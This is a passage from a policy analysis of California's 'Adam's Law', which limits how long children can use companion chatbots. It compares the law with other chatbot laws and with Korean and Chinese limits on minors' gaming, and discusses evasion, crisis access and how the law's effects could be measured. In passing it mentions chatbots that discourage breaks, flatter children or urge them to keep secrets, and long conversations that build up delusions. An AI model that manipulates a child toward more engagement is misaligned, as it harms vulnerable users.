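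The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, or encouraging the child to hide their use or get around parental controls. A reply such as "please don't leave yet" would probably break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers ending every answer with a friendly question, which also keeps a conversation going.

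Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm because a company did not apply the limits.

### Reminders and bans on chatbot behaviour

California's 2025 law, SB 243, requires companies to remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. This summary comes from *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law does not require any reminder for a child who chats for two hours and 50 minutes. Under Adam's Law, the same child would have to stop after an hour and could chat for no more than two hours that day.

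Adam's Law deletes the three-hour reminder requirement and sets no later date for the deletion. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the old requirement will probably end six months before the new limits begin. The trade group TechNet had complained that the two laws overlapped, which may be why the legislature deleted the older rule. Companies can keep their reminders during the gap, but neither law would require them to.

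In 2025, OpenAI added break prompts to long ChatGPT sessions, but users can dismiss them. A similar prompt on TikTok reduced teenagers' average daily use by only a minute and a half, so reminders that are easy to ignore probably have little effect. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI that also relied on prompts, telling users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

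Most American states have concentrated on disclosure and safety. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by 1 September. All 12 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer suicidal users to help. Some require repeated notices in long conversations. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include tools that let parents manage screen time and measures against features that maximise engagement, such as points and rewards. A tool that a parent has to find and switch on is much weaker than a limit that applies until a parent changes it. Few gamblers set a deposit limit unprompted, and parents may be no more likely to set a time limit for their children.

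New York has gone further in restricting how chatbots behave. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), a law signed on 28 October prohibits a dozen features when a companion chatbot interacts with someone under 18. These include flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, warned that several categories are broad or undefined, which could make them hard to enforce. A time limit is easier to check, but it doesn't distinguish between flattery and help with algebra.

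A bill in the US Congress, the CHATBOT Act, would set time and memory limits for children under 13. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) justifies them by citing the risk of "chatbot drift", in which long conversations become less safe. That risk is a reason to limit each session, whereas a daily limit makes more sense if the worry is that chatbots take time away from sleep and friends. But an hour may be too long to prevent drift. In the Claude conversations described in the previous section, delusions often built up over 30 to 50 exchanges, and a child who sends one message a minute could reach 50 within the hour.

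### South Korea's night-time ban

The table compares California's limits with the earlier ones on gaming.

| Rule | Ages | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, November 2011 to December 2021 | Under 16 | No online computer games from midnight to 6am |
| China, from November 2019 | Under 18 | 1.5 hours a day, or 3 hours on public holidays, and no play from 10pm to 8am |
| China, from September 2021 | Under 18 | 8pm to 9pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays only |
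| California, from July 2027 | Under 18 | 1 hour per session and 2 hours a day with each company, unless a parent changes it |

South Korea intended its ban to help children sleep and to prevent gaming addiction. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use*, used national surveys from 2011 to 2015, with almost 244,000 responses. They compared changes among adolescents aged 15 or below, whom the ban covered, with changes among those aged 16 or above. The ban reduced daily internet use by 3.6 minutes in 2012 and 3.2 minutes in 2013, with no significant reduction in 2014 or 2015. It did not change sleeping hours or internet addiction.

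The average drop of 3.6 minutes could reflect a larger change in a few children. The average would have dropped by the same amount if 6% of the younger group had each given up an hour of late-night gaming and the rest had changed nothing. But those children should then have slept more, unless they spent the hour on something else. The survey measured internet use as a whole, so its data can't be used to tell whether children evaded the ban or replaced games with videos.

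In *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, Lee, Kim and Hong (2017) used the 2011 and 2012 rounds of the same survey and found that the ban increased sleep by a minute and a half. It reduced the probability of internet addiction by 0.7 percentage points but raised the probability of being a heavy internet user by 1.6 points. The two studies differ on whether the ban affected sleep or addiction at all, but in both, any effect was too small to matter much to a typical teenager.

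South Korea also had a milder system that let parents or minors choose the hours when games were unavailable. *게임 셧다운(shutdown)제 정책이 청소년의 게임사용시간에 미치는 효과 연구* found no effect of either the ban or the milder system on the time young people spent playing. California combines a compulsory limit with parental choice, so its rules may also fail to reduce use.

South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld the ban in 2014, according to the Korea Economic Institute. *Korea to lift game curfew for children* (Bahk, 2021) reports that the ministries responsible gave two main reasons for ending it. Children had moved to mobile games, which the ban did not cover, and to videos and social media. The ministries also thought the ban could infringe children's right to make their own decisions.

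A dispute over the game Minecraft hastened the end of the ban. *Shutdown System Abolished from 2022... Only the 'Game Time Selection System' Remains* (Han, 2021) describes how Microsoft, which owns the game, announced that it would apply the ban to users under 16 as it merged its account systems, and how teenagers protested. The ban ended on 1 January 2022. Larger game companies must still let parents block games at chosen times.

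The Korean ban failed partly because it covered only one kind of game on one kind of device, so it could do little once children had phones. California's law covers a company's companion chatbots on any device children use. It also limits total time, which the Korean ban never did.

### China's limits on minors' gaming

China's limits resemble California's more closely because they cap daily time. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined more than seven billion hours of play on about 2.4 billion gamer profiles. The records came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track playtime. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. They first studied the 2019 rule, then repeated the analysis for the stricter 2021 rule.

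| Measure | 2019 rule: 11 weeks before and after | 2021 rule: 11 weeks before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts playing heavily in a given week | 0.77% before, 0.88% after | 0.44% before, 0.59% after |
| Average weekly play per account | 1.64 hours before, 1.76 after | 1.29 hours before, 1.51 after |

Heavy play rose slightly after both rules began. It rose by more in several countries without a rule like the 2019 one, including Belgium, Poland and Sweden, so the increase does not mean that the 2019 rule backfired. The odds of heavy play rose by 14%, and Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance to treat only a doubling as important. A comparison with other East Asian players found no significant change.

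The records do not include players' ages, which is a serious problem when evaluating a rule that applies only to children. Tencent, a large Chinese game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playtime on its games in September 2020. If minors had the same share in Unity's records and the rule halved their playtime, total playtime would have fallen by about 3%. Average playtime actually rose by 7%, so growth among adults could easily have hidden a large fall among children. Even if every minor had stopped playing heavily, the overall rate of heavy play might have dropped by only about a sixteenth.

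The data also come mostly from small companies' games. If large companies enforced the rule and small ones did not, children may have moved to the games in Unity's records, which would raise playtime there even if children were playing less overall. Zendle and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their data are good evidence that the rule did not greatly reduce heavy play across this part of the market, but weak evidence about children in particular.

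The 2021 rule looks more effective in surveys of children. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, followed 459 rural adolescents for a year from September 2021. Weekly play fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours among those who initially scored as addicted to their smartphones, and from 2.7 to 2.4 hours among the others. The first group's average addiction score fell below the cut-off for addiction.

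Yang and colleagues credit the government's restrictions for the decline, but they had no comparison group, and the adolescents were a year older by the end. Some of the decline among those with high addiction scores would probably have happened anyway, as with the panel of Norwegian machine players. This problem affects the other group less, but its weekly play fell by only about 20 minutes over the year, mostly in the second six months.

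In December 2021, Zhou, Liao and colleagues surveyed 430 adolescents who had played for at least two hours a day before the rule (*Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, 2024). When the adolescents wanted to play but could not, 59% watched short videos, 36% played sports, 32% slept, 14% used a family member's identity and 3% rented someone else's account. They could choose more than one answer.

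About 85% of the pupils neither borrowed an identity nor rented an account. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers recruited pupils through their teachers and asked them to admit to breaking a rule. Those who broke it had previously played about 4.4 hours a day, compared with an average of 3.5 for the whole sample. About 21% of pupils in rural areas broke the rule, compared with 11% in urban areas. The heaviest users and those with less supervision may therefore be the least likely to follow a limit.

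The survey also gives reason to doubt that the 2019 rule worked. Every participant reported playing for at least two hours a day before September 2021, even though the rule limiting minors to an hour and a half had been in force for almost two years. Some had probably borrowed accounts. Others may have stayed within the rule by playing different companies' games, because each company monitored only its own players.

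### Borrowed accounts and other companies' chatbots

California's daily limit has the same weakness. A child can spend two hours with each company's chatbot, so three companies' chatbots would allow six hours a day. Some services are also much less careful than the largest ones. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* describes a growing market in pornographic chatbots made outside the well-funded companies. A child who reaches the limit on ChatGPT could turn to a more dangerous chatbot, as gamblers can end up on more dangerous sites when they move to unlicensed ones.

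Switching could still be less common with chatbots than with games. Unity's records contained more than a million games, probably from tens of thousands of companies, while a few companies make the best-known chatbots. Switching is also harder for someone who has become attached to a particular character. But a student who wants help with an essay can get it from any of the best-known chatbots.

Borrowing an adult's account may be easier for children in California than it was in China, where game companies checked real names and sometimes faces. The age bracket a phone supplies does not show who is using the phone, so a child can use a parent's. A child can also open a second account that the company takes for an adult's. Parents might not object, since some Chinese relatives may have lent their identities willingly.

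Chatbot companies have an advantage over game companies in detecting children who use an adult's account. OpenAI now estimates whether a ChatGPT user is a minor from signs such as the age of the account and the times of day it is active. This could identify some of these children, but it would also wrongly restrict some adults until they verified their age with a selfie.

The limits could also work as intended and still have little effect on screen time. Most of the heavy gamers whom Zhou and colleagues surveyed turned to short videos. If children do the same when a chatbot stops answering, the benefit depends on whether an hour of videos is better for them than an hour with a chatbot. California's new restrictions on social media feeds may make that switch less appealing to children under 16, but they do not cover older teenagers.

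### Adults without limits and children without help

The limits end on a person's 18th birthday. Yet young adults aged 18 to 25 have told researchers that they felt dependent on chatbots, and an AI may have made a 19-year-old patient's delusions harder to treat. A government can protect young adults without treating them as children, as Britain does with its lower stake limit for gamblers under 25. California gives adults some safeguards, including a protocol for suicidal users, but no right to a daily limit or a break.

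The time limits could cut off a child in distress, because Adam's Law makes no exception for conversations about abuse or suicide. The law does require companies to refer children at risk of suicide or self-harm to crisis services. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat, it must notify a linked parent, provided this would not put the child at risk of serious harm, or make it easy to reach a crisis line. A company could also show crisis contacts when time runs out.

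These measures would not help every child. A lonely or frightened child may not be in immediate danger and may not want to call a stranger. According to ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, a Stanford study found that one in eight adolescents use chatbots for mental health advice. The daily limit counts all use, so a teenager who uses a chatbot for two hours of homework in the afternoon would have no time left to ask it for advice that night.

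A parent can fix this by linking an account and raising the limit, but children without a parent willing to do so keep the strictest settings. This protects the children who have the least supervision, but they may also have the fewest people to talk to. The law could reduce this conflict by letting a child finish a conversation about safety, or by exempting schoolwork from the daily total. Either exception would give children another way around the limit, for example by starting every conversation with a homework question.

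### Arguments for and against the law

Adam's Law passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Padilla, who co-wrote the law, said that California was acting to "prevent another repeat of the social media disaster". Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, said that companies had released powerful products to children with "vastly inadequate protections". Even without showing that chatbots are addictive, supporters can argue that the evidence of harm is incomplete, that children are less able to judge the risks, and that a limit parents can lift is a small burden for most families.

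This argument is stronger for the law as a whole than for its time limits. Crisis referrals and restrictions on romantic roleplay directly address the worst reported cases. No study has shown that harm begins at two hours a day. The adults in the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab all averaged less than half an hour a day, so a two-hour limit may affect few people, though teenagers may use chatbots more.

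OpenAI supported the final bill. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Ann O'Leary, a senior OpenAI executive, negotiated with the bill's authors and said the bill would "set the standard for AI youth safety". During the talks, OpenAI also argued that chatbots differ from social media because they have no continuous scroll and most teenagers use them for specific projects. If that is true, the limits will rarely affect OpenAI's teenage users, which makes the limits easier for the company to accept.

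OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. A year earlier it had favoured a federal pause on state AI laws, but by 2026 it faced growing legal pressure over harm to children. It also charges many users a flat monthly fee, so it loses little when one of them stops after two hours. Its support is therefore weak evidence that the limits will work, though it suggests that large companies consider them practical.

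The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) opposes time limits set by government. In an August 2026 report that discusses the federal CHATBOT Act and SB 243's reminders, ITIF argues that such limits undermine parents' authority, burden companies and increase the use of age checks. It also expects lawsuits on free speech grounds and warns that children can get around limits by opening several accounts or borrowing someone else's.

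China's experience supports the point about evasion well. The point about parents applies less to Adam's Law, since a parent who disagrees with a limit can change it. ITIF also objects that such rules would require what most platforms already offer, but if so, they should not burden those platforms much. Under Adam's Law, limits apply unless a parent turns them off, whereas at present a parent has to turn them on.

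Age checks are a harder problem. EFF argues that the CHATBOT Act would pressure companies to check users' ages even though the bill does not explicitly require it. Adam's Law creates similar pressure, because a company that does not determine ages must apply children's limits to adults, and few companies would want to cut off paying customers after an hour. The free speech question will probably go to court, and South Korea's ruling is of little use in predicting how American judges will decide it.

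Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of the law too prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network argued that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032. These smaller companies must still follow the time limits, but they will face the least outside scrutiny even though they are the most likely to attract children who have reached a limit elsewhere.

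### Data that could show an effect

Researchers need to know how long children use chatbots before 1 July 2027. The most useful figure is the share who exceed one hour in a session or two hours in a day, since the limits should change little for anyone else. Suppose 5% of teenagers chat for three hours a day, and the law cuts their use to two hours. Average daily use among all teenagers would fall by only three minutes, much like the early effect of South Korea's ban, even though every heavy user cut back by a third.

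To estimate the effect of the limits, researchers could compare the change among 17-year-olds between autumn 2026 and autumn 2027 with the change among 18-year-olds, as in the research on American betting laws. Comparing June with July would be misleading because school holidays change how much teenagers use chatbots for homework. Using these ages also avoids confusion with California's social media law, which covers only children under 16. The three-hour reminder ends in January, which is another reason to collect the first measurements in 2026.

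A second test is whether teenagers' recorded time jumps just after they turn 18, as it should if the limits restrict use. Company records alone could exaggerate the jump, because a teenager who had been borrowing a parent's account might return to their own. Researchers could avoid this by recording use on volunteers' phones, as in the American experiment on social media. They could then also see whether children moved to other companies' chatbots or to videos, though they would miss time on someone else's device.

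Comparing California with other states would help measure the limits' effects only if companies apply them in California alone. If OpenAI and others introduce them nationwide, researchers will have to rely more on comparisons between age groups.

Researchers would need to measure sleep, loneliness, schoolwork and time with friends as well as use, because children could use chatbots less without being better off. These measurements would matter most for children who were heavy users before the limits began. Researchers should also follow similar 18-year-olds for comparison, because heavy users often cut back without any rule. Emergency visits for self-harm would capture the most serious cases, but they are rare and have many causes.

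From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the figures. Referrals could fall because fewer children were in crisis, or because children had less time to mention a crisis. To distinguish between these explanations, the state would need figures by age and some measure of what happened to children after their time ran out.

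Companies should also publish how many children have a linked parent account and how many parents raise or lower each limit. If most parents raise the limits, the law will mainly have prompted parents to set up parental controls. If few parents link an account, the limits will be close to compulsory.

The law does not require companies to publish any of this. Their first audits are not due until 2029, and the full reports will be confidential. The public will see only high-level summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have let qualified researchers use anonymised audit data, but the final law does not. Independent researchers will therefore have to collect their own baseline data before July 2027 or persuade the companies to share theirs.
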